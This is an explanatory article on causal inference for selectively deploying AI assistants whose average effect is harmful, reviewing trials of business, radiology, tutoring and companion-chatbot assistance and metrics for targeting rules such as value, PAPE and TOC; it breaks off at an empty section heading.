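# Deciding which users an AI system should serve when its average effect is harmful

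## Average effects, group effects and individual effects

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text or code, or keeps its user company. Researchers test its effects on people in the same way that medical researchers test drugs, by randomly choosing who gets it and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. People who evaluate AI call these randomised trials "human uplift studies". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, consider the name a misnomer because in some of the trials people do no better with the AI than without it.

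Suppose that in a trial, users with an AI assistant end up worse off on average than users without it. The operator could withdraw the assistant, but some users may have gained from it despite the harmful average. Selective deployment would mean offering the assistant to those users and withholding it from everyone else, much as doctors prescribe certain cancer drugs only to patients whose tumours carry a particular marker. Whether an operator can do this depends first on what it means for a user to have gained.

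### Two outcomes for each user, one of them unseen

One measure of how things turn out for a user is her score on a test. Y(1) is the score she would get if she had the assistant, and Y(0) is the score she would get if she did not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the individual effect of the assistant on her.

Nobody can observe both the score a person gets under one treatment and the score they would have got under another. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teachers know her score at the end of the year, but they will never know what she would have scored that year on the standard programme.

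The "without" outcome is easy to forget when the "with" outcome looks good. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study, found that participants were less lonely after four weeks with a chatbot. But every participant had a chatbot, and the researchers warned that holidays or the change of season could explain the drop. People "without" the AI system may also have other help. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding tools, so an effect is always relative to what the comparison group is using.

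Holland allows that one can get both scores from the same person by giving her the assistant on Monday and taking it away on Tuesday, under two assumptions. Her response must not depend on when she is tested, and using the assistant on Monday must not affect her result on Tuesday. Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch but much less so for someone who is learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant was enough to lower people's scores on problems they then faced alone, so Tuesday's score would partly reflect Monday's session.

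### What randomisation recovers

A trial gives up on the individual and aims at the mean. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users, and because an average of differences equals a difference of averages, researchers can estimate its two halves from different people:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y | assistant] − E[Y | no assistant]

Here E is the mean and Y is the observed score. The left-hand equality is arithmetic. The right-hand one holds because the coin toss that decides who gets the assistant doesn't depend on how users would have scored, so the people who get it are representative of everyone, apart from chance differences.

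Researchers can lose that fairness after the coin toss. In their first experiment Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people online to solve twelve fraction problems, some of them with the model GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more problems with no help. Afterwards they dropped participants who had failed an attention check or had solved fewer than three of the first twelve. A person who could not do fractions could survive that filter by asking GPT-5 for the answers, while a person in the control group could not. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 control participants and only 6 of 191 with the assistant. The remaining control group solved 74 per cent of the final problems, against 57 per cent for the AI group, but some of that gap may have come from the filter. For a second experiment the researchers screened everyone on a pretest taken before the assistant appeared. The two groups then lost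 similar shares of people, and the gap came out at 77 against 71 per cent: still a harm, about a third of the size. (The second experiment also changed what the control group saw on screen, so the filter need not account for all of the shrinkage.)

The same logic reaches groups. If chance splits the whole population fairly, it also splits the beginners fairly, and the over-sixties, and any other set of users that the researchers can define by something true of them before the trial began. Comparing beginners who got the assistant with beginners who did not gives the group effect for beginners, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

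τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where X is whatever the researchers measured about users beforehand.

Estimating effects for groups does not reveal the effect on each individual, however small the groups are. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which the 20 members of Zeus's extended family face a heart transplant, and it lists what would happen to each of them with and without the operation. Ten would die with it and ten without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six relatives and save six others. A trial could reveal only the equal death rates, which one would also expect if the operation had no effect on anybody. Splitting the family by sex helps somewhat. Six of the ten women would die with a transplant and four without, and the reverse is true for the men, so the operation is good for men on average. It would still kill three of the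 ten men, which the textbook's invented table shows but a real trial could not.

When an analyst uses a group's estimated effect to predict one person's effect, the expected squared error is the variation in individual effects within the group plus the error in estimating the group effect (Imai, 2026, *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*). A larger trial reduces only the estimation error. Reducing the variation within the group requires knowing more about each user, and even then trial data can at best bound the number of people the assistant harms in a group that benefits on average.

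### When the sign changes

An effect modifier is a characteristic with which the effect varies, whether or not it causes the variation. In another example from *Causal Inference*, a transplant does more harm to Romans than to Greeks, possibly because Greece has better heart surgeons. If so, retraining Rome's surgeons would remove the difference. Experience with AI may be a particularly unstable modifier. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to benefit little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools.

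How a person uses the assistant cannot define the groups, because it comes after the assignment. Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in their second experiment what they had used the assistant for. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, those who asked for hints 76 per cent, and those who said they had not used it 89 per cent. People who did not use the assistant had roughly the same experience as the control group, who solved 77 per cent, so the extra 12 percentage points probably reflect the sort of people they were. Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons need not be causal. An operator deciding whom to serve also does not yet know how each person will use the assistant.

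For selective deployment the direction of the effect in each group matters more than its size. Imagine an assistant with 1,000 users and an outcome measured in points, where more is better. With the assistant, 300 users each score 4 points higher than they would have without it, and the other 700 each score 3 points lower. The gains add up to 1,200 points and the losses to 2,100, so the average effect is −900 ÷ 1,000, or −0.9. Two quite different populations have the same average:

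| Population of 1,000 users | Effect on 300 users | Effect on the other 700 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses equally | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Everyone loses, some more than others | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Some gain and some lose | +4 | −3 | −0.9 |

The average effect is the mean of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of users: (0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × −3) = −0.9. A negative average therefore means that at least one group loses, but not necessarily that any group gains. In the case where everyone loses but some lose more, the assistant is six times as harmful to the 700 as to the 300. A trial might well detect that difference, but the 300 would still be better off without the assistant, so the operator should serve nobody. Selecting users is worthwhile only when some gain and others lose. If the operator served only the 300 who gain, the average outcome over all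 1,000 users, which statisticians call the value of the rule, would be 1.2 points higher than if it served nobody.

This last pattern is a sign reversal, which statisticians call a qualitative interaction. Gail and Simon, who devised a test for it in 1985, noted that such reversals often have major therapeutic significance, whereas differences in size alone usually matter less in the clinic. A treatment that harms one group and helps another does so whether its effect is measured as a difference or a ratio, but whether effects differ in size can depend on the measure. In an example from *Causal Inference*, a treatment raises the risk of death from 80 to 90 per cent in one group and from 10 to 20 per cent in another. The risk difference is ten percentage points in both groups, but the risk ratio is about 1.1 in the first and 2 in the second, so there is effect modification only on the ratio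 scale.

The 1,000-user example simplifies the problem by assuming we already know which 300 users gain. Suppose instead that a sign-up questionnaire selects 250 users, of whom 200 gain 4 points and 50 lose 3. The group effect is (200 × 4 − 50 × 3) ÷ 250, or +2.6. The effect on the remaining 750 is about −2.1, so the sign still reverses between the groups. But no user gains 2.6 points, and 50 of the users selected for the assistant lose 3.

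### Harmful on which measure, and when

A real assistant affects several outcomes, so whether its average effect counts as harmful can depend on which one the operator considers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant, followed by an unaided quiz on the library. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the tasks took about 23 minutes with the assistant and 25 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Quiz scores averaged 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. A manager who only wants the code quickly would conclude that the assistant hardly matters, but one who will need staff able to catch mistakes in AI-written code has reason to worry.

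Often the two outcomes are the same skill measured at different times. Bastani and colleagues randomised roughly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam they later sat without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

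Getting help from AI now does not always harm performance later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI during the session added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which makes the immediate result slightly less certain.

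For companionship, when the effect is measured matters at least as much. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as much as talking with a human stranger. But the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester students in which two weeks of daily chats with a supportive bot did no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

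Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version or another every weekday for four weeks. At the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, so an operator who judged by the first day would have picked a warm version. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also reported more sadness at parting from the AI, and the month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

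Somebody has to choose which outcome should count, because that cannot be determined statistically. The 1,000 users who split into gainers and losers on unaided skill might all be gainers on speed.

### What the operator switches on or off

"Serving" a user can mean giving her the whole product, turning on one feature, or offering advice on a single case. Holland calls whatever a treatment acts on a "unit", which may be a person, a household or a plot of land. For an AI assistant, the unit may be a task or a session.

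In a trial, Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's warmth, whether it could remember earlier chats, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Personal conversations raised people's reliance on it by almost 9 points. An operator worried about reliance might therefore restrict personal conversations and leave every user with access to the rest.

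In the courtroom research that Imai describes, the user is a judge deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. The research compares decisions that judges make alone with decisions they make with an algorithm's recommendation. The natural unit here is the case, so a rule based on such an experiment would pick the cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. The person who gains or loses as a result is often the defendant.

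Whatever the unit, *Causal Inference* explains, potential outcomes make sense only if the treatment is one definite thing and one unit's outcome does not depend on what other units receive. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI products. An expert told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began refusing more requests after an update, under the same name, while the team was still planning its study. Students in one class swap answers, so a pupil without the assistant may be helped or harmed by a neighbour who has it. In that case, the class may be a better unit than the pupil.

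Sessions are the hardest case because a lesson is meant to change what the pupil can do in the next one. If the operator scores each session by whether the pupil finished the homework, every session could show a gain while the pupil's own ability declines over the term. For outcomes like ability, the person is a safer unit than the session, even though software could switch the assistant on and off by the minute.

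## What trials of AI assistance show about who gains and who loses

A group of 1,000 users in which 300 gain and 700 lose is much harder to find among real people than to invent. The trial of AI assistance that comes closest to showing both gainers and losers took place among small businesses in Kenya.

### A business assistant in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 business owners to one of two groups. One group of 322 got an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message over WhatsApp, and the other 318 got links to business training guides. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could ask for more detail on any of them. The median owner was 26 and had been running the business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms and fast-food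 restaurants.

The guides were a placebo, used because people who receive any kind of help may think harder about their business or report more optimistic figures to the researchers. Otis and colleagues expected almost nobody to read the guides, and only one of the 640 owners later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations. They surveyed the owners three times before handing out the assistant and four times afterwards. Of the 640 owners, 622 answered all four later surveys, so dropouts can hardly have distorted the comparison, whereas exclusions may have distorted Liu and colleagues' first experiment with fractions.

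On average the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.06 to 0.16. Otis and colleagues then split the owners at the median of their pre-trial scores on the same index. The weaker half did 0.09 standard deviations worse with the assistant than without it (−0.15 to −0.03), or about 8 per cent of revenue or profit. The stronger half did 0.19 better (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15 per cent. They estimated the gap between the two halves at 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48).

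Taken at face value, these numbers support selecting users even though the average effect was not harmful. Serving every owner raises mean performance by about 0.05 standard deviations. Serving only the stronger half, who gain 0.19, raises the mean across all owners by nearly 0.10, because the weaker half no longer loses anything.

How much to trust the split depends on when the researchers chose it. According to the online appendix to their final paper, Otis and colleagues registered their analysis plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first survey after receiving the assistant. The plan listed three ways to divide the owners: by past performance, by gender and by how often they already used ChatGPT. The assistant's effect did not detectably differ by gender or prior ChatGPT use.

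Trying three splits raises the chance that one of them will look important by luck, so the researchers corrected for it. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero. After correction, the p-value for the gap between weaker and stronger firms was 0.03. In a separate correction covering the main results, the p-value was 0.02 for the harm to weaker firms and 0.09 for the gain to stronger ones. The evidence for the harm and the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gain. All the results were weaker when the researchers put revenue and profit on a log-like scale, which they reject because it bunches firms near zero.

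In 2024, Otis and colleagues also split participants into halves by how much a machine-learning method estimated they would gain. The lower half lost 0.27 standard deviations (−0.43 to −0.12) and the upper half gained 0.35 (0.14 to 0.56). Both intervals exclude zero. Strong performers were much more common in the upper half. This would be better evidence of a sign reversal than the registered split, but the researchers added it as a supplementary check, and the appendix to the final paper no longer has a section on it.

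### The numbers held and the explanation did not

Otis and colleagues released the first version of the Kenyan paper in December 2023 and a second in February 2024. They revised their explanation in another 2024 version, trimmed the estimates in a later preprint, and published the final paper in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

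| Version | Weaker firms | Stronger firms | Gap, in standard deviations | Why the effects differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about 10% worse | just over 20% better | – | Weaker owners asked about much harder tasks |
| February 2024 | about 8% worse | just over 15% better | 0.27 | Weaker owners asked about harder tasks |
| Revised 2024 | about 8% worse | just over 15% better | 0.27 | Owners picked and carried out different advice |
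| Later preprint | nearly 10% worse | perhaps over 15% better | nearly 0.25 | Owners picked and carried out different advice |
| Final paper | nearly 10% worse | perhaps over 15% better | over 0.20 | Owners picked and carried out different advice |

The gap shrank somewhat and the wording about stronger firms became more cautious, but the signs of the effects stayed the same. In the first two versions, the explanation was that weaker owners did badly because they took harder problems to the assistant. But when Otis and colleagues went back to the messages, they found no meaningful difference in what the two halves had asked. They trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it would have been by always guessing the more common answer. The two halves also received similar advice.

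Owners of weaker and stronger firms used the assistant differently. Among weaker firms, those with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report offering discounts or advertising. A discount loses money if it brings in no extra customers. Stronger firms showed no such increase in discounts or advertising. Their owners more often credited the assistant with something specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé or finding another source of power during blackouts.

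The second explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it like the first, by exploring the text after they knew the result. They had registered seven possible mechanisms in advance, including better management practices and better use of time, and found no effect on any of them that remained statistically significant after correction. The two explanations suggest different remedies. The assistant could decline hard questions if those cause the harm. If generic advice is the cause, it could stop recommending discounts to shops that cannot afford them, and the operator might not need to turn anyone away.

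### Radiologists and the errors of the AI

Business owners could ask the Kenyan assistant about anything, but an experiment with 140 radiologists tested AI assistance on a much narrower task. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the probability that the patient had each of 15 conditions. Of the 140, 107 read 60 cases each, seeing an AI system's estimates for half of them. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without the AI's estimates.

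Each radiologist read dozens of cases with the AI and dozens without it, so the researchers could estimate the AI's effect on each individual. They measured error as the distance, in points, between a radiologist's estimate and a reference answer. The most harmed radiologist was 1.3 points further off with the AI and the most helped was 1.4 points closer, whereas the radiologists' errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

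Chance accounts for some of that spread. After shrinking the individual estimates towards the mean to allow for it, the researchers found that the half of the radiologists who benefited more had gained 0.47 points on average and the other half had lost 0.36. But they formed these two groups from the results, so the comparison indicates how well a perfect predictor could separate gainers from losers. A hospital would need a predictor it could use beforehand.

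The researchers looked at years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, but none of these predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. The first two had seemed promising in earlier studies. When the researchers combined all three, the radiologists with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points (−0.24 to 0.38) and those with the lower predicted benefit gained 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.41), so the combined prediction did not identify who would benefit more.

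Diagnostic skill did no better at predicting which radiologists would gain from the AI. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, less accurate radiologists appeared to gain much more (p < 0.001). When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The first analysis is misleading because of regression to the mean. Suppose a radiologist has an unlucky day and misjudges several cases without the AI. On average, she will do better on her next attempt, with or without help. If an analyst uses those unlucky readings both to measure her skill and to calculate how much the AI improved her, she will seem unskilled and will seem to have gained a lot.

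The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists' accuracy. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer, it made radiologists 0.68 points more accurate (0.49 to 0.87). When it was 20 to 40 points off, it made them 1.5 points less accurate (−2.3 to −0.8), and when it was more than 80 points off, the loss was 16.8 points (−24.3 to −9.4). Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size. The radiologists evidently could not reliably tell which AI estimates to ignore.

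Here, whether the AI helps or harms depends on the case rather than the person. A hospital cannot act on this directly, because the AI's error becomes known only once somebody has established the right answer. The researchers suggested instead giving each radiologist a set of test cases with and without the AI, and using the results to decide whether to provide it. That is practical for someone who reads thousands of similar images. It would be harder for a shopkeeper, who makes far fewer decisions and waits longer to learn how they turned out.

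### Low skill predicts gain in some trials and loss in others

The Kenyan result surprised Otis and colleagues because the earlier experiments they reviewed had found that the weakest performers were the most likely to benefit from AI. Those experiments covered customer support, consulting and business writing. An operator who had read only those trials would offer an assistant to novices first, but in Kenya that rule would have selected the half of the owners whom the assistant harmed.

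When a study compares people with their own earlier performance, regression to the mean can make weak performers appear to gain most. It cannot easily explain the Kenyan result, because weak firms in the control group should have rebounded as much as weak firms with the assistant, so comparing the two groups cancels out the rebound. Regression to the mean would also have made the weak firms look better than before, whereas those with the assistant did worse than the controls.

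Otis and colleagues think the task explains the difference. In the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the task, and the AI's suggestions were mostly good or mostly bad. A weak writer could catch up with a strong one by copying a good draft, without having to judge it. The business owners in Kenya each received about two dozen suggestions of mixed quality and had to choose among them. On this account, less skilled people benefit more when the assistant replaces the skill they lack, but do worse when they need that skill to use the assistant well.

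The account only partly fits the radiologists. They too had to decide when to follow the AI, and its large errors misled them, but the better diagnosticians were not detectably better at resisting those errors. Reading an X-ray and knowing when to distrust an AI may be separate skills. "Low skill" also means something different in each setting. Otis and colleagues divided the owners by revenue and profit, which depend on a shop's location and its owner's savings as well as on judgement. An owner with a poor location may gain little from advice, however well they choose which advice to follow.

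In the earlier trials, AI raised performance on average and weak performers gained most, but strong performers may also have gained, only by less. Only the evidence from Kenya suggests that AI helped people with strong baseline performance and harmed those with weak baseline performance. One trial is weak evidence for a rule that favours strong users everywhere.

### Tutoring, where the average is harmful

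The GPT-4 tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial lowered unaided exam scores by 17 per cent on average, whereas neither the Kenyan assistant nor the radiologists' AI had a clearly harmful average effect. When the average effect is harmful, an operator would want to know whether some users still gained.

The size of the average loss, 17 per cent of the control group's average score, limits how many students could have gained. For half of them to have gained anything, the other half would have had to lose more than 34 per cent on average, which is possible but a large loss. If only a tenth gained a little, the rest would have lost about 19 per cent on average, which is hard to tell apart from everyone losing 17. The more harmful an assistant is on average, the smaller the group that gains is likely to be, which makes that group harder to find.

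Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes many more participants than measuring the average effect. If a trial is split into two equal groups, the estimate for each is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the estimate for everyone, because it uses half as many people. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 again. The difference is therefore about twice as uncertain as the average effect, and measuring it equally well takes four times as many people. In the Kenyan trial, the interval for the average effect is 0.22 standard deviations wide and the interval for the difference is 0.42. Shen and Tamkin's trial of learning to program had 52 participants. Splitting its AI and control groups by experience would leave about 13 people in each of the four resulting groups, far too few to detect anything but a very large reversal.

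The larger 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues also found harm. An analyst could divide the participants in its second experiment by pretest score, since everyone took the pretest before the assistant appeared.

In the other follow-up study, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised average test scores, so AI tutoring is not always harmful either. Whether a student gains may depend on how the teacher or the software organises the session, which an operator can change for everybody.

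### Companions and loneliness

The people most drawn to companion chatbots may also be the most vulnerable to harm from them. If so, an operator might serve sociable users and turn away lonely ones. But lonely people also have the most to gain from company, which is a reason to do the opposite. The available studies cannot show which policy is right.

In the four-week experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), every participant had a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways, combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversations. Comparing these groups shows the effects of voice and topic, but without a group that had no chatbot, the experiment can't show the effect of having one, either on average or for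 any group.

People in the trial who became attached to others easily, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier at the end of the month than others who had started out equally lonely. But they might have become lonelier that month anyway. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether these traits modified the chatbot's effect or only predicted loneliness. Heavier users also ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk, and growing loneliness may have led them to talk more.

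An operator can learn something about features from the design. Compared with freely chosen conversations, personal ones reduced socialising among people who already saw little of others (p = 0.02). This was one of many comparisons and needs to be replicated, but an operator could restrict personal conversations for some users. Similar findings about emotional dependence are harder to use because Fang and colleagues took their "initial" measure of dependence after participants had spent a week with the chatbot. The groups based on that measure may therefore partly reflect the chatbot's own effect.

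In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 participants either to talk to Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games without a chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

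Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that vulnerable people would report larger effects on their social lives. A clustering algorithm sorted the Replika users into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, using their first-day answers about loneliness, self-esteem, mental health, social health and neuroticism. The two groups reported effects of similar size (p = 0.40).

This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the researchers counted how far each person's answer lay from "neutral" and ignored the direction. Someone who found Replika moderately harmful to her relationships would get the same score as someone who found it moderately helpful. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable user and helped all the others by the same amount, the two clusters would have looked identical. The comparison also relies on users' beliefs about how the chatbot had affected them. Measuring the effect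 on vulnerable people would require comparing loneliness between those who used Replika and those who played word games, and the estimate would be imprecise because only 31 vulnerable people used Replika.

The largest of these studies is a survey rather than a trial. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported well-being 0.48 points lower (0.25 to 0.70) than those who used it mainly for other reasons. People with few friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from it. The researchers note that unhappiness may lead people to use AI companions, rather than the companions making them unhappy.

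Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not observe whether anyone became lonelier. They also did not find that the link between AI companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people with small social networks (estimated difference 0.07, interval −0.14 to 0.28). The survey therefore does not establish the claim in the Stanford University news service's headline, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*.

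For heavy use in general, the survey shows the opposite pattern. Among users with an average social network, well-being was 0.25 points higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the difference was 0.36 points for users whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for those whose network was one standard deviation larger. People with few friends who used chatbots intensively thus reported higher well-being than people with equally few friends who used them lightly. This doesn't prove a benefit, just as the headline result doesn't prove a harm, but an operator who turned away isolated users because of this survey would be misreading it.

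Following people over time only slightly clarified whether chatbot use harms them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 439 users, out of an initial 1,182, who answered a second survey about a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged with their chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Initial engagement did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for engagement a year on. They measured that later engagement, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so someone who had lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern.

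### Has any trial demonstrated a sign reversal?

By the usual standard, showing that AI assistance helps one group of users and harms another requires a 95 per cent interval wholly above zero for the first group and wholly below zero for the second. A convincing gap between the groups is not enough, and none of these trials meets the standard. The Kenya trial comes very close, with clear harm to weaker firms and an interval for stronger firms that extends only to −0.02 at its lower end.

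Gail and Simon's test for sign reversals is slightly easier to pass. With two groups, it requires one estimate to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.645 below. The published p-values imply that the Kenyan estimates just pass, with a p-value of about 0.035. But Otis and colleagues had planned three ways of splitting the owners, and multiplying the p-value by three to allow for that gives roughly 0.1. The trial strongly suggests a reversal, and a repeat of similar size could well confirm it.

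The radiologists' AI helped in some cases and did harm in others, beyond reasonable doubt, but nobody could have sorted those cases in advance by how wrong the AI was. In the tutoring trials, where the average harm is clearest, no group of students who could be identified beforehand has yet been shown to learn more because they had the assistant.

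## What a targeting rule must achieve

Suppose a repeat of the Kenyan trial confirmed the reversal, with the assistant helping some business owners and harming others. The operator would still have to decide whether to switch the assistant on for each new owner who signed up. A targeting rule bases that decision on something the operator knows beforehand, such as the owner's past revenue. Past revenue will sometimes wrongly predict whom the assistant helps, and so will anything else the operator is likely to know. The operator therefore needs to work out how many mistakes the rule can make before following it does more harm than withdrawing the assistant.

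### The value of a rule

Let π(X) be 1 if the operator serves users with measured characteristics X, and 0 if not. In terms of potential outcomes, each user's outcome under the rule is

π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0) = Y(0) + π(X)[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In words, everybody starts from the outcome they would have had without the assistant, and the people whom the operator serves add their individual effects to it. Users with the same X all get the same decision, so their individual effects average out to the group effect, τ(X). The mean outcome over the whole population is then

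E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)]

The first term is the mean outcome if the operator serves nobody, so no rule can change it. The second term is what the rule adds to that mean or takes away from it. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, define the value of a rule as this difference from treating no one.

Each group the operator serves adds its group effect, weighted by its size, and the other groups add nothing. The value is therefore highest when the operator serves every group with a positive effect and no group with a negative one. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, call this the first-best rule. They subtract the cost of a treatment from the outcome, so the rule serves only the groups that gain more than it costs to serve them.

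"Ideal" means the best possible using only the characteristics in X. In the earlier example, where 300 users gain 4 points and 700 lose 3, a perfect rule has a value of +1.2. An operator with only the sign-up questionnaire can do no better than serve the 250 users identified by their answers, who gain 2.6 points on average, for a value of 0.25 × 2.6, or +0.65. The operator would need to ask better questions to get closer to +1.2.

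### Better than serving nobody

An operator who knows nothing about individual users can serve everyone, which changes the mean outcome by the average effect, or serve nobody, which leaves it unchanged. A targeting rule is worth having only if it does better than serving everyone when the average effect is positive, or better than serving nobody when it is negative. In the example, serving everyone has a value of −0.9. A rule with a value of −0.5 would improve on that, but users would be better off still if the operator served nobody.

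Two common scores for targeting rules use easier comparisons. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, proposed the population average prescriptive effect, or PAPE. It is the mean outcome under the rule minus the mean outcome if the operator served the same number of people at random:

PAPE = E[π(X)τ(X)] − p × E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where p is the share of users whom the operator serves. When the average effect is negative, subtracting the second term raises the score.

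The other score starts from a ranking of users by how much they are likely to benefit. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, as the average effect among the top-ranked share of users minus the average effect among all users. Researchers plot the TOC for every share, from the top of the ranking down to the whole population, and often report the area under the curve. *Direct Learning of Treatment-Benefit Rankings for Restricted Mean Survival Time in Randomized Trials with Censoring* (2026) uses this score to judge rankings of patients by how much survival time a treatment gives them.

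If a rule classifies 60 per cent of the gainers and 60 per cent of the losers correctly, the operator serves 180 gainers, who gain 720 points in total, and 280 losers, who lose 840. The net loss is 120 points, so the value of the rule is −0.12. But 460 users picked at random would have lost 414 points, so the PAPE is +0.29. The 460 users served lose 0.26 points each on average, compared with 0.9 for the whole population, so the TOC is +0.64. Both scores are positive because the rule sorts users better than chance, but an operator who used the rule on the strength of those scores would still do more harm than good.

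| Rule | Gainers served | Losers served | Against serving nobody | Against the same number at random | Against serving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | +1.20 | +1.47 | +2.10 |
| Right about 70% of each | 210 | 210 | +0.21 | +0.59 | +1.11 |
| Right about 60% of each | 180 | 280 | −0.12 | +0.29 | +0.78 |

*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes the PAPE from the TOC because the PAPE holds the proportion of people treated constant. But at any one cut-off, the two scores make the same comparison, since a random group has the same average effect as the population. Multiplying the TOC by the share served gives the PAPE (0.46 × 0.64 = 0.29).

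Neither score shows whether anyone gains. In the earlier example where everyone loses, ranking the 300 users who lose only 0.2 points first gives a TOC of +0.7 for the top 30 per cent, and the curve stays above zero until it reaches the whole population. The operator should serve nobody, although the ranking is perfect. Adding the average effect back to the TOC corrects this. Since the average effect here is −0.9, serving the top-ranked users produces a net gain only if their TOC exceeds 0.9.

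These scores were designed for other problems. Imai and Li assume that the average effect is positive, and observe that if it is harmful, the best random rule is to treat no one and the value alone is enough to judge a rule. When the treatment is beneficial, a bad rule can still have a high value. In their illustration, a rule that treats 80 per cent of people achieves a better mean outcome than one that treats 20 per cent because the treatment is good for most people, although choosing the 80 per cent at random would have worked better. Yadlowsky and colleagues wanted to compare ways of ranking people when somebody else would decide how many to treat.

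The choice of comparison matters for beneficial treatments too. Imai reports results from Project STAR, an American experiment in which small classes raised young children's writing scores by 3.65 points on average. A machine-learning rule that gave small classes to 67 per cent of the children raised average scores by 1.43 points more than giving them to the same share at random, with a standard error of 0.71. Imai's figures imply that the rule did only about 0.24 points better than giving every child a small class.

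### How accurate a rule has to be

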